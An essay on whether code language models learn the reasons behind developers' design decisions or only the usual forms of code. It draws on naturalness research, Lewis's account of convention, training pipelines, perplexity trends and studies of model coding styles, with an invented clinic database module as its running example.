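# Do language models learn how developers make design decisions, or only how code usually looks?

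## Conventions, design decisions and what models are trained on

Language models learn to write software mostly from code that people wrote for other people to read. Companies collect this code from public hosting sites such as GitHub, along with the history of each change and the discussions in which developers argued over it, and train a model to predict the text. The model's code usually runs and looks like the work of an experienced programmer, with familiar names and files where a reader would look for them. Researchers disagree about whether models have learned only how code usually looks. Models may also be able to pick up the rules of a particular project, or may have learned something about why developers structure programs as they do.

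The question arises because code has two audiences. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* that a computer has to execute code and people have to understand it. Names and formatting matter a good deal to people but make no difference to what the program does. A programmer could rename every variable to `x1`, `x2`, `x3` and the program would run exactly as before. Developers still prefer to read and write code in familiar forms because these make its meaning easier to see.

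### Laws, mores and coordination

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) defines a coding convention as a syntactic restriction that the programming language's grammar does not impose. It divides conventions into "laws", which a team states and enforces, and "mores", which are common practices that nobody has set out as rules. A line-length limit in a style guide would be a law. Mores are harder to follow because they cannot be seen in any single file and programmers often do not know they exist.

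Teams care about both names and formatting. In one example from the 2014 paper, a Microsoft developer submitted a class for review in February 2014. Nothing was functionally wrong with it, but a colleague objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` weren't descriptive enough and that one line was too long. The developer changed the names to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. About a third of the code reviews that the researchers examined contained feedback of this kind. Their system, NATURALIZE, dealt only with names and formatting, though they note that conventions also cover the layout of classes and the relations between parts of a program. In this wider sense, a convention is a regular way of writing or organising code that a community or project follows, whether or not anyone has written it down.

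The best-known philosophical account of why people keep to such rules is David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It begins with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination would suit them all. Drivers on a two-lane road, for example, hardly care whether they keep left or right, as long as everyone does the same. Two programmers who each write functions for storing data face a similar problem. Suppose each gets a payoff of 1 if both use the same prefix for the function names, whether `save_` or `store_`, and 0 if the prefixes differ, since readers then have to search for both. Once they have settled on a prefix, neither gains by changing it alone.

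On Lewis's first definition, a regularity is a convention in a group if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do. His later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, also requires that all this be common knowledge and that there be some rival regularity which people would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it. The possible rival is what makes a convention arbitrary. Nobody needs to have agreed to anything, because precedent is enough: each past case leads people to expect the same next time. (Critics think that Lewis demands too much conformity. Margaret Gilbert's counterexample is a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes that few members still send. A style guide that half the code ignores is the software equivalent.)

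A convention can be arbitrary in this sense even when there are other reasons to follow it. American drivers keep right partly because the highway patrol would otherwise stop them, and their cars have the steering wheel on the left. Lewis still counts the rule as a convention because he would drive on the left, regardless of the patrol, if he expected everyone else to.

Some conventions have a further reason that would still hold if the whole group switched at once. One way to identify them is to ask what the group would lose by switching. A team that changed every `save_` to `store_` would lose only the time spent on the change, but if it stopped checking user input for malicious commands, it would lose a defence against attackers, even if everyone stopped together. Many cases lie in between. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues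 that arbitrariness comes in degrees and that almost everything is at least a little conventional.

### An invented example: the database module

The developers of a hypothetical clinic booking system have a rule that every write to the database, meaning every addition, change or deletion of a record, goes through one module. A module is a part of a program that the other parts use through a fixed set of functions. Code that cancels an appointment therefore calls the module's `save_appointment` function instead of sending commands to the database directly.

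Unlike the prefix `save_`, the rule about the module is not entirely arbitrary. If the developers all agreed to write to the database from wherever they liked, their code would be consistent in a sense, but they would lose something. What they would lose depends on why they have the rule, and there are at least two possibilities. The module may log every write, including who changed which record and when, because the clinic has to show an auditor a complete history. Or the module may be the only place with commands specific to the current database product, so that the team can switch products by rewriting one module.

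Even here part of the choice is conventional. The team could have put the logging somewhere else, provided that everyone used the same place.

On an ordinary day the audit reason and the replacement reason call for the same code. They come apart in less ordinary cases:

| New code | If the reason is the audit log | If the reason is a replaceable database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A direct write, using only commands that every database on the team's shortlist accepts | Leaves a gap in the log | Does little harm |
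| A direct bulk import, using a command peculiar to the present database, after the database has begun to keep an equally complete log of its own | Does no harm | Adds code that the team must rewrite when it changes database |
| A direct read, using a command peculiar to the present database | Does no harm | Costs as much as a direct write, though the rule covers only writes |

The rule permits the direct read, but a developer who knew that the team wanted to replace the database would avoid that read.

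### Design decisions and rationale

Putting all writes in one module is a design decision, meaning a choice among several working ways to structure a program. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic demonstration that working programs can differ in structure. Its example is a program that takes lines of text, forms every version of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

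Parnas compared two designs for it. The flowchart design has one module for each main step (reading, shifting, sorting, printing), and the modules all work directly on the stored text. Small experiments suggested to him that most programmers would propose roughly this design. In the information-hiding design, one module stores the lines, and the other modules access the characters only by calling its functions. Both designs work, and Parnas remarks that the two programs could even be identical after assembly into machine code, but they differ in how easy they are to change. Changing how characters are packed into memory means editing every module in the flowchart design and only the storage module in the information-hiding design. However, the information-hiding design runs more slowly unless the programmers use special tools to remove the many calls between modules. The replacement reason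 for the clinic's module is the same argument applied to a database instead of the computer's memory.

A developer's rationale is the reason for a design decision, including the alternatives the developer rejected. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, observe that researchers have no standard definition. Some include the problem, the alternative solutions and the arguments for and against each, while others include only a solution and its arguments. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025), in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*, use simple pairs of a decision and its reason. In the clinic's case, a full rationale might read, "We need a complete history of changes. We considered letting the database log them, but its log could not identify which staff member made each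 change, so the module logs them."

Developers who write down the reasons for their design decisions can do so in several places. One is the commit message, a note attached to a commit, which is a saved change in a project's history. Dhaouadi and colleagues call these messages a main source of rationale in projects with many scattered contributors. Another is the architecture decision record, a short text file under version control that describes a single decision. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) traces this format to the software architect Michael Nygard. A third is the pull request, which consists of a proposed change, its description and the discussion that leads to its acceptance or rejection. In open-source projects, contributors usually make the change in their own copy of the project and submit it from there for review (*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute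 to Software Development?*, 2026).

### How a model comes to this record

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. If the clinic's code were in the data, training would raise the probability of `save_appointment` at each point where a developer had called it. This objective doesn't determine how the model makes a good prediction. The model might match similar lines elsewhere, find the module among the project's other files, or use something like knowledge of what the module is for.

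Early training mostly uses short stretches of text, often single files. Many developers of coding models now add a stage called midtraining, which uses much longer documents, but few have published how they build it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage in detail for two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The documents run to 256,000 tokens, up from 8,000 in earlier training, and at the new length one document can hold most whole repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their history). Material from issues and pull requests makes up 40.8% of the tokens, and whole repositories make up another 20%. A further 10% comes from recorded runs of coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Most of the remainder repeats earlier training data.

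The projects accepted all 12.1 million pull requests, so proposals that reviewers rejected outright are missing, along with the arguments that led to their rejection. Each document starts with facts about the repository, the date, the list of files and some of the code, and the model learns to reconstruct the change that the developer submitted. It also includes the description, linked issues and review discussion where they exist. A smaller set of documents follows a file through successive commits, and the model has to predict the commit messages as well as the edits.

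Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Language models now generate much of this material. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned on about 430,000 agent runs, most of them generated by another language model, GLM-5.2. The coding model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) was fine-tuned on data that included agent runs whose results had passed a check by execution, and a judging model ranked candidate answers for accuracy, usefulness and style.

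In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. The reward often comes from tests. The Qwen Team split real pull requests into the faulty code, the fix and the tests, and built environments in which running the code distinguishes the faulty version from the fixed one. They rewarded the model for completing the task and penalized it for unfinished runs and malformed commands. Another kind of reward measures how closely the model's patch (its set of changed lines) resembles the one the human developers accepted.

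In the clinic example, a direct write and a call to `save_appointment` earn the same reward from tests unless a test checks the log. But a similarity reward favours the call whenever the human patch contained it, even if its author was only following habit.

### Three grades of learning

Lewis remarks that a child may conform to the conventions of a language without any reason for doing so, and that such a child is not party to them. The reason he has in mind is the expectation that other people will conform. A developer's reason is usually about the program rather than other people, but a developer can also keep to a rule without having a reason to. For models, it helps to distinguish three grades.

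*Reproducing a convention* means writing code in the form that was usual in the training data. Suppose that most public programs like the clinic's keep their database code in a separate module. A model that only reproduces conventions will do the same in the clinic's project, so it will appear to be following the clinic's rule. One could test for this by giving the model a small project in which every feature writes to the database directly, because such a model would add a database module there too.

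*Adapting to a convention* means picking up a project's own form from its code or history, even where it differs from the usual one. A model that adapts would find `save_appointment` in the clinic's files and call it without being told to, but in the small project it would write to the database directly, like the neighbouring code. Switching between projects in this way would be evidence of adapting. Calling `save_appointment` in the clinic's project would not be enough, because the clinic's rule matches the usual form.

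*Tracking the reason* means following a convention where its reason holds and departing from it where the reason fails. A project's history may not show what the reason is. Lewis describes a similar difficulty with precedents. If I phoned you yesterday and called back when the line dropped, and today you phone me and the line drops again, "the original caller calls back" and "I call back" both continue yesterday's practice. Only a case where the two descriptions call for different actions can show which one we are following. Similarly, a thousand writes through the clinic's module fit the audit reason and the replacement reason equally well.

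A test for tracking therefore needs a contrast case, a pair of tasks alike except for the fact that justifies the convention. Suppose the clinic wants to import two million old appointments, which would take the module all night because it saves them one at a time. The project's documents give the audit log as the reason for the rule. In one copy of the project, the module keeps the only log, while in the other, the database keeps an equally complete log itself. A model that tracks the reason uses the module in the first copy and the fast bulk import in the second. If the documents instead give the reason as keeping the database replaceable, the database's log no longer matters, and the model should use the module in both copies.

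A model that only adapts to the surrounding code would use the module all four times, because that code always does. A model that had learned to drop the module at any mention of a database log would get the audit pair right and the replacement pair wrong. Asking a model to explain the rule would produce different evidence, since a model could explain it correctly and still write the import the wrong way.

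## The view that models absorb human conventions and the reasons for them

The case that models learn developers' reasons starts from an older, less controversial idea, which Allamanis and colleagues call the naturalness hypothesis in their survey. It holds that software is a form of human communication, so large collections of code have statistical properties similar to those of ordinary text, and that engineers can use these properties to build better tools. They trace the idea to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who urged programmers to concentrate on explaining to other people what they want the computer to do. If developers write for readers, and readers understand familiar forms most easily, developers will keep repeating those forms and a statistical model can learn them.

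The hypothesis is about the forms of code. It extends to developers' reasons only if developers also write down why they change code, and a model can't predict this writing well without learning something about those reasons. Good experimental evidence supports the hypothesis. Extending it to reasons rests mostly on an argument, although OpenAI's recent figures on how well its models predict unseen code are also relevant.

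### Measuring how predictable code is

Researchers measure predictability with cross-entropy. They give a language model some text that was not in its training data. At each position they take the probability p that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and compute −log₂ p, which is the token's surprisal in bits. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens U in the text T:

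H = (1/|T|) × Σ −log₂ p(U)

The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, three bits if the probability was 1/8, and zero if it was 1. One bit less means that the model gave the correct token twice the probability. Training lowers the same quantity, except that here it is an average and the logarithm has base 2.

Abram Hindle and colleagues provided the first evidence for the naturalness hypothesis in 2012, using n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, essentially by counting how often that sequence occurred in the training text. It has no information about what a program does, yet it predicted code better than it predicted English. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) puts the gap for Java at 3 to 4 bits per token, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

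The simple, strict grammar of programming languages doesn't seem to explain on its own why code is more predictable than English. In earlier work, Casalnuovo and other colleagues removed the keywords, operators and delimiters from code, and the corresponding small words (prepositions, pronouns and so on) from English, and the gap in predictability grew to between 4 and 8 bits. The code that remained was mainly names, which account for almost 70% of the characters in code. This result is surprising because programmers invent names all the time, but they evidently use those names in very regular ways.

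### Inferring a project's conventions

In 2014, Allamanis and colleagues applied this regularity in NATURALIZE, a system meant to find a project's naming and formatting conventions without anyone having to state them as rules. They had reason to think developers cared about these conventions, because almost a quarter of the code reviews they examined contained suggestions about names.

Suppose a developer asks for a better name than `res`. NATURALIZE collects the short sequences of tokens around each use of `res` and looks for the same sequences in the project with a different name in that place. The names it finds are the candidates. It then rewrites the code with each candidate in turn and scores each version y, which has N tokens, by

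s(y) = (1/N) × log P(y)

where P is the probability under an n-gram model that the researchers trained on the project's own code. (This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so higher is better.) The system suggests a candidate only if its score beats that of the original by more than a set threshold. Common names don't win automatically. `i` is very common in Java, but the sequence `QueryResults i` is rare, so the system would hardly ever propose `i` there.

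Where a project is inconsistent, NATURALIZE makes no suggestion. It also leaves some unusual names alone. Programmers often give an unusual name to something that does an unusual job. The researchers did not want the system to replace all such names with common ones, so they swapped every rare name in the training text for a single placeholder token. The placeholder appeared mostly in unusual contexts, so the system could predict that a rare name belonged in such contexts. Its exceptions fit the programmers' reason fairly well, but the researchers knew that reason and the model used only the surrounding code.

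The researchers tested the system by altering names and formatting in existing code and checking whether it suggested the originals. Its top suggestions for names were right 94% of the time, and its mean accuracy on formatting never fell below 96%. They also submitted 18 patches based on its suggestions to five popular open-source projects. The projects' developers accepted 14 according to the paper's abstract, but 12 according to a later passage.

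NATURALIZE therefore adapts to conventions, since it picks up each project's own form. The researchers also describe a version that mixes two models:

P(y) = λ × P_global(y) + (1 − λ) × P_project(y)

The global model learns from many well-regarded projects. With λ at 1, the system would only reproduce what is usual in those projects, and with λ at 0, it would follow only the current project. Either way, it works from counts of short sequences, so adapting to a project's names is poor evidence that a system understands why the project uses them.

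### Why developers repeat themselves

Code could be highly predictable even if developers don't choose familiar forms for the reader's sake, because there might usually be only one sensible way to write a given piece of code. To find out whether this is the case, Casalnuovo and colleagues started from the dual-channel account, in which code has two channels, one from human to machine and one from human to human.

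Human readers can't work out what code does as quickly and reliably as a computer can. Familiar forms help them, so developers have a reason to prefer those forms to other correct versions. The account therefore predicts that if C₁, …, Cₙ are different ways of writing the same computation M, p(Cᵢ | M) should be much larger for one or a few of them than for the rest. For example, `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` are equivalent to a machine, but most programmers would write the first, much as English speakers say "bread and butter".

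The researchers took 30 popular Java projects and 30 popular Python projects from GitHub and trained n-gram models on 70% of the projects in each language. They rewrote expressions in the remaining projects without changing their meaning, for example turning `a <= b` into `b >= a`, and compared the surprisal of the two versions. One of their models had a cache, which gives extra weight to patterns in nearby code and so picks up local style. For some of the rewrites, they asked people with Java experience which version they preferred.

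| Rewrite, in Java | Rise in surprisal, general model (bits) | Rise in surprisal, model with cache (bits) | Questions on which most people preferred the more predictable version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the two sides of + or × | 0.70–0.80 | 2.82–2.97 | 65% |
| Flip a comparison | 1.17–1.22 | 1.91–1.96 | 80% |
| Add needless parentheses | 0.32–0.33 | 0.54–0.58 | 50% |
| Remove needless parentheses | No significant change | 0.36–0.44 | 67.5% |
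| Exchange names between variables of the same type | 0.68–0.80 | 0.84–0.97 | Not asked |
| Exchange names between variables of different types | 1.61–1.73 | 2.23–2.33 | Not asked |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the median.)

With one exception, developers had written the more predictable version. For swapped sums and products, the general model gave the original about 1.7 times the probability of the rewrite, and the model with the cache gave it about 8 times. So projects have habits of their own on top of those of the wider community. In Python, where the researchers could test only comparisons, the cache did not help, and they suggest that a shared "Pythonic" culture may matter more there than the individual project. Rewriting also did less harm to expressions that were unusual to begin with, which they take as a sign that conventions are weaker in unfamiliar code. (The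 rise from exchanging names shows that names matter to these simple models. Later experiments removed the names to see how far larger models depend on them.)

Removing parentheses was the exception. It made `time / (1000.0)` more predictable by 13.9 bits, but it made `element ^ (element >>> 32)` less predictable by 11.3 bits. The operator `>>>`, which moves the binary digits of a number to the right, is rare, and the researchers think that developers add parentheses around rare operators to make the order of operations clear. Here the usual form depends on what a reader needs, and a model that looks at six tokens at a time has learned this pattern. This result comes closer than any other in the study to supporting the view that developers' reasons leave patterns in code that models can learn. But the n-gram model has learned only which operators come with parentheses. It would still predict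 them if every programmer became fluent in `>>>` and the reason for adding them disappeared.

The human results are weaker than the corpus results, but they still suggest that predictability is a rough guide to what programmers like to read. Sixty people completed the survey through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, after passing a short test of reading Java. They chose the version that the model scored as more predictable 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked pairs with especially large differences in score, so one might have expected a higher figure. On questions about added parentheses, the majority preference matched the model's scores only half the time.

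### From forms to reasons

All of this concerns choices within a line of code. You could not learn from an n-gram model why the clinic's developers send every write through one module. Supporters of the view that models also absorb the reasons for conventions point to other training data, in which developers discuss such decisions.

In *Temporal Code* (2025), Kenneth Reitz, a programmer best known for the Python library Requests, argues that models learned "how code becomes" because they were trained on commit messages, pull requests and reviews as well as finished programs. One of his examples is login code. The finished version may look clean and complete, but its history might begin with a basic version, followed by a commit to "hash passwords before storing" (scramble them so that a thief cannot read them), then a fix for missing usernames after a user complained, then work on speed.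 A model trained only on the finished file could learn what the code does, but with the history it could also learn what prompted each change and the order in which developers tend to address different concerns. Reitz thinks this is why coding assistants often suggest adding logging before trying to make a program faster.

The essay contains no experiments, and that habit could easily come from tutorials that give the same advice. Reitz also claims more than he needs to when he credits models with understanding the psychology of programming. A more modest version of the argument is stronger. Training improves a model's predictions of everything in the record, including the sentences in which developers give reasons. Knowing the reason makes those sentences easier to predict, so training should favour a model that works the reason out.

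The clinic's project provides a numerical example of this. A developer opens a pull request that writes directly to the database, and a reviewer replies, "Please use the module, otherwise we lose". The reviewer might then mention the audit log or the freedom to change database. Suppose the two are equally common in projects of this sort. A model that has learned only how such objections usually go will give each a probability of 1/2, so its loss is one bit whichever comes next. Another model has inferred from earlier discussions that the clinic has to satisfy an auditor. It gives the audit log a probability of 0.99, so its loss is about 0.01 bits if the reviewer mentions the log.

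The same fact would also help that model predict a test of the log, a commit message that mentions auditors, and an exemption for the bulk import once the database keeps its own complete log. A model could in principle learn each of these separately, but learning one fact that predicts them all is simpler. The Nemotron training documents include review discussions and commit messages, from which a model could learn such facts. SWE-RL applies reinforcement learning to past software changes, with the aim of recovering developers' reasoning.

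In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a general form of the idea about economy. He describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor and a predictor are equivalent because a token predicted with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce a smaller file. Pachocki makes no specific claim about developers' reasons, but if a reason is a short description that accounts for many scattered edits and comments, a good enough compressor of software histories ought to find it.

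### OpenAI's models on unseen code

Pachocki also published figures on how well 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the models of late 2026, predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had held out of training. The figures are log-perplexities, which are cross-entropies calculated with natural logarithms.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell roughly seven times as fast after February 2026 (about 0.156 a year) as before (about 0.022 a year). At the later rate, the probability that a model gives to the correct token rises by a geometric average of about 17% a year, compared with about 2% before.

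This is evidence for the view that models absorb how developers work. The models are getting better at predicting how a particular group of programmers writes, on files they haven't seen. Memorized public code would not help a model much with functions and habits peculiar to OpenAI.

The exact shape of the trend is in doubt. In the post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the sudden acceleration came from OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years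 of accumulated research at once. This would matter more for forecasts than it does here, because the models predict the code better whatever the cause.

A more relevant difficulty is that these figures describe base models, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own loss curve, that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code as assistants. The omission is large. Mowshowitz points out that prediction hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period mostly to later training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.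 Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a given base-model perplexity still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier.

Supporters of the view can reasonably answer with Raschka's argument in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. A base model might have learned a good deal about why developers make their choices but use little of that knowledge until reinforcement learning on programming tasks brought it out. If so, we could not tell from the base model's loss whether it had the knowledge.

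### What an average leaves out

But average loss does not show which regularities a model has learned. In the clinic example, knowing the reason for the rule reduced the total loss by about one bit, or 0.0005 bits per token if the pull request and its discussion run to 2,000 tokens. OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, 0.156 nats per token per year, is about 0.225 bits per token, or 450 bits over a document of that length. A model could make nearly all of that gain by getting better at names, punctuation and standard phrases. Raising the probability of every correct token by 1% would reduce the total loss by about 29 bits, even if the model learned nothing new about the clinic's auditors.

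Someone who holds the view can reply that models learn the easy regularities first. Once a model gets punctuation and standard phrases nearly right, it has to learn harder things to improve further, and these include developers' reasons. This is plausible, but the improvement could also come from learning other hard things, such as the names of a company's internal services or the exact wording of its error messages. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Likewise, nobody had predicted the level of loss at which models would learn developers' reasons.

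The objection is equally a problem for sceptics. A model could learn many of the reasons for conventions with almost no visible effect on its average loss, so the nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 does not show that OpenAI's models learned no reasons in those years.

A better measurement would look at particular choices. Casalnuovo and colleagues compared the probabilities of two forms of code with the same meaning. One could instead keep the two forms fixed and vary the reason for choosing between them. In the contrast case of the clinic's bulk import, R would be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a model writes the fast bulk import and the probability that it uses the module. The model's score would be R in the copy of the project where the database keeps its own complete log, minus R in the copy where only the module keeps one. When the audit log is the reason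 for the rule, a model that has learned only the usual form should score about zero, and a model that tracks the reason should score well above zero. With the replacement reason, both should score about zero.

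## The view that models learn the form of code without its reasons

People who doubt that models learn developers' reasons can accept that training rewards good prediction, but they argue that a model can predict code very well just by knowing the usual conventions. In most code the reason for a convention holds, so programmers follow it, and a model that always expects the usual form will nearly always be right. Knowing the reason improves the model's predictions only where that reason would lead a programmer to depart from the convention.

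### When the data cannot separate reason from habit

Data cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that give it the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. If that ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however much data there is.

The clinic's database module shows how this can happen. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 places where developers in projects like the clinic's wrote to a database. In 990 of them, the module kept the only audit log, and the developers used the module. The other 10 were bulk imports where the database already kept a complete log, so the developers skipped the module and used a faster command specific to that database. The surrounding code shows which kind of log each project had.

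Now compare two models. "Habit" gives the module a probability of 0.9 everywhere. "Reason" gives it 0.9 in the ordinary cases and 0.1 in the 10 exceptions, which leaves 0.9 for the direct write. Their losses, measured as before, are:

| Model | Loss on 990 ordinary cases (bits) | Loss on 10 exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit | 150.5 | 33.2 | 183.7 |
| Reason | 150.5 | 1.5 | 152.0 |

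In each exception, knowing the reason lowers the loss by log₂(0.9/0.1) = log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, that is about 0.03 bits per case. Without the exceptions, the two models would have the same loss, even with another million ordinary cases.

So models can learn reasons from code, provided that the reasons make a difference somewhere in it. Ten exceptions are enough evidence, since they favour Reason over Habit by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. But training changes the model in small steps that reduce the average loss, rather than by weighing hypotheses, and learning the reason would reduce that average only slightly here. Habit could reduce it more by giving the module a probability of 0.99 everywhere instead of 0.9. Its total loss would then fall by 103 bits to 81, which is lower than Reason's. Only after that would the reason be the main thing left to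 learn. Learning it would save 6.6 bits in each exception if the model became as confident about the exceptions as about the ordinary cases.

Learning a reason also lowers the loss only if that reason predicts the exceptions. The clinic's other possible reason, keeping the database replaceable, doesn't predict them, because it calls for the module in all 10. A model that had learned it would give the module a probability of 0.9 everywhere and have the same loss as Habit. The exceptions also don't distinguish the audit reason from a slightly longer habit, "use the module except for bulk imports". To rule out that habit, the data would need to include the other half of the contrast case, a bulk import in a project where only the module keeps a log.

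The argument doesn't show that models learn only habits. If the habit and the reason tie, something other than the data determines which one the model learns, such as which is easier for the network to represent. The calculation also counts only the code, not the review comments that the reason would help to predict.

### The defaults that models bring with them

A model that had learned mostly habits would repeat them in new code. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in names. They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, solve problems from the programming-competition site Codeforces, and compared the models' solutions with human solutions from before 2020. The models tended to use longer names and more snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `max_length`) than the humans did.

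The researchers then looked for the same features in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to papers on the preprint server arXiv. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Models may well have contributed to this rise, but the study can't establish that they did. Some of the trends began before language models were widely used, fewer appeared in C and C++, and the researchers did not measure how much of the code models had written. Python's official style guide also recommends snake_case, so programmers had another reason to adopt it.

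The competition experiment is more direct evidence that models have default styles, although contestants write in a hurry and nobody has to maintain their code. It also showed that the models' style changed with the prompt. When GPT-4.1 had only the problem description, its Python solutions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the human ones. (This measure compares how often two texts use each word, and is 1 when the proportions are identical.) When it had a human solution to revise, the similarity was 0.50. For Llama 4 Maverick, the similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.85. Some of this increase is copying, but these models could evidently write in more than one style.

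*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) extended the comparison to six languages. It divided repositories created in September 2025 by whether a commit message mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. Repositories with a mention had longer names and more often used the form already usual for function names in their language. In Python, 80.2% of function names were in snake_case, compared with 73.2% in the other repositories. In Java, 85.6% were in camelCase (as in `maxLength`), compared with 77.8%. A mention doesn't prove that a model wrote the code, and developers who mention these tools may differ in other ways. But if models are responsible, they are reproducing each language's conventions rather than imposing one style on all of them.

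Coding agents have recognizable styles. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) told five agents apart across 33,580 pull requests. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 97.2%. But most of the difference may be in how agents describe their work. In *AgenTag* (2026), a classifier scored 0.89 using only the text of pull requests and commits, and 0.91 when it also used the code.

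Names are weak evidence about reasons. It matters more if a model keeps to its usual choice in a project where that choice is bad. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the initial code of five projects to which Python is poorly suited, such as a low-latency trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

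The models' recommendations poorly predicted which languages they used. They may have learned from prose which language suits a job, and from code to start in Python regardless. But Python is also a reasonable language for a first sketch, and the models may have interpreted "initial code" as a sketch.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a more specific case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Karpathy had written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. Nanochat trains a model on eight processors, which have to combine their results during training. Programmers usually do this with a standard component from the machine-learning library PyTorch, but Karpathy had written his own routine. Language models kept suggesting the standard component even though nanochat didn't need it. They also kept adding the kind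 of error handling that a commercial product needs.

This is close to a contrast case, since the models pushed the usual form where the reason for it was missing. It is also one programmer's recollection of models from 2025. In a February 2026 post quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He listed improvements in quality, long-term coherence and tenacity, but agents could improve in these ways without getting better at noticing that a standard component is unnecessary.

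Some evidence suggests that newer models fit their choices to the project. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* covers 810 responses from Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, to requests such as "add caching" in four new projects. (A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again.) Some choices never varied, such as the payment service, which was Stripe whenever the researchers could extract a choice. But Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 57% of its caching choices, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Fable 5's reasoning in one response was that the project had no database and ran as a single process, so a small cache in memory was enough. The response added that the team could switch to Redis, a widely used caching program, once there were several processes.

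That looks like a proper rationale, since it includes the rejected alternative and the conditions under which that alternative would be better. However, custom code rose from 11% to 21.4% of all choices between the two models, so Fable 5 may just have a newer habit and an explanation to go with it. Running the same request in a copy of the project that uses several processes would help to show which is true. Amplifying, which sells such research to toolmakers, did not include this comparison.

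### A compiler written by agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler for C in early 2026. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust that can compile the Linux kernel. The project cost just under $20,000. Carlini built the tests and specified some of the design, including the type of intermediate representation (the form in which a compiler holds a program between source code and machine instructions).

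Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the project real progress and a milestone because the agents had kept a coherent architecture across a whole system, while earlier tools had been good mainly at local tasks. The first major commit already contained the basic structure, and he praised the design documents. He compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

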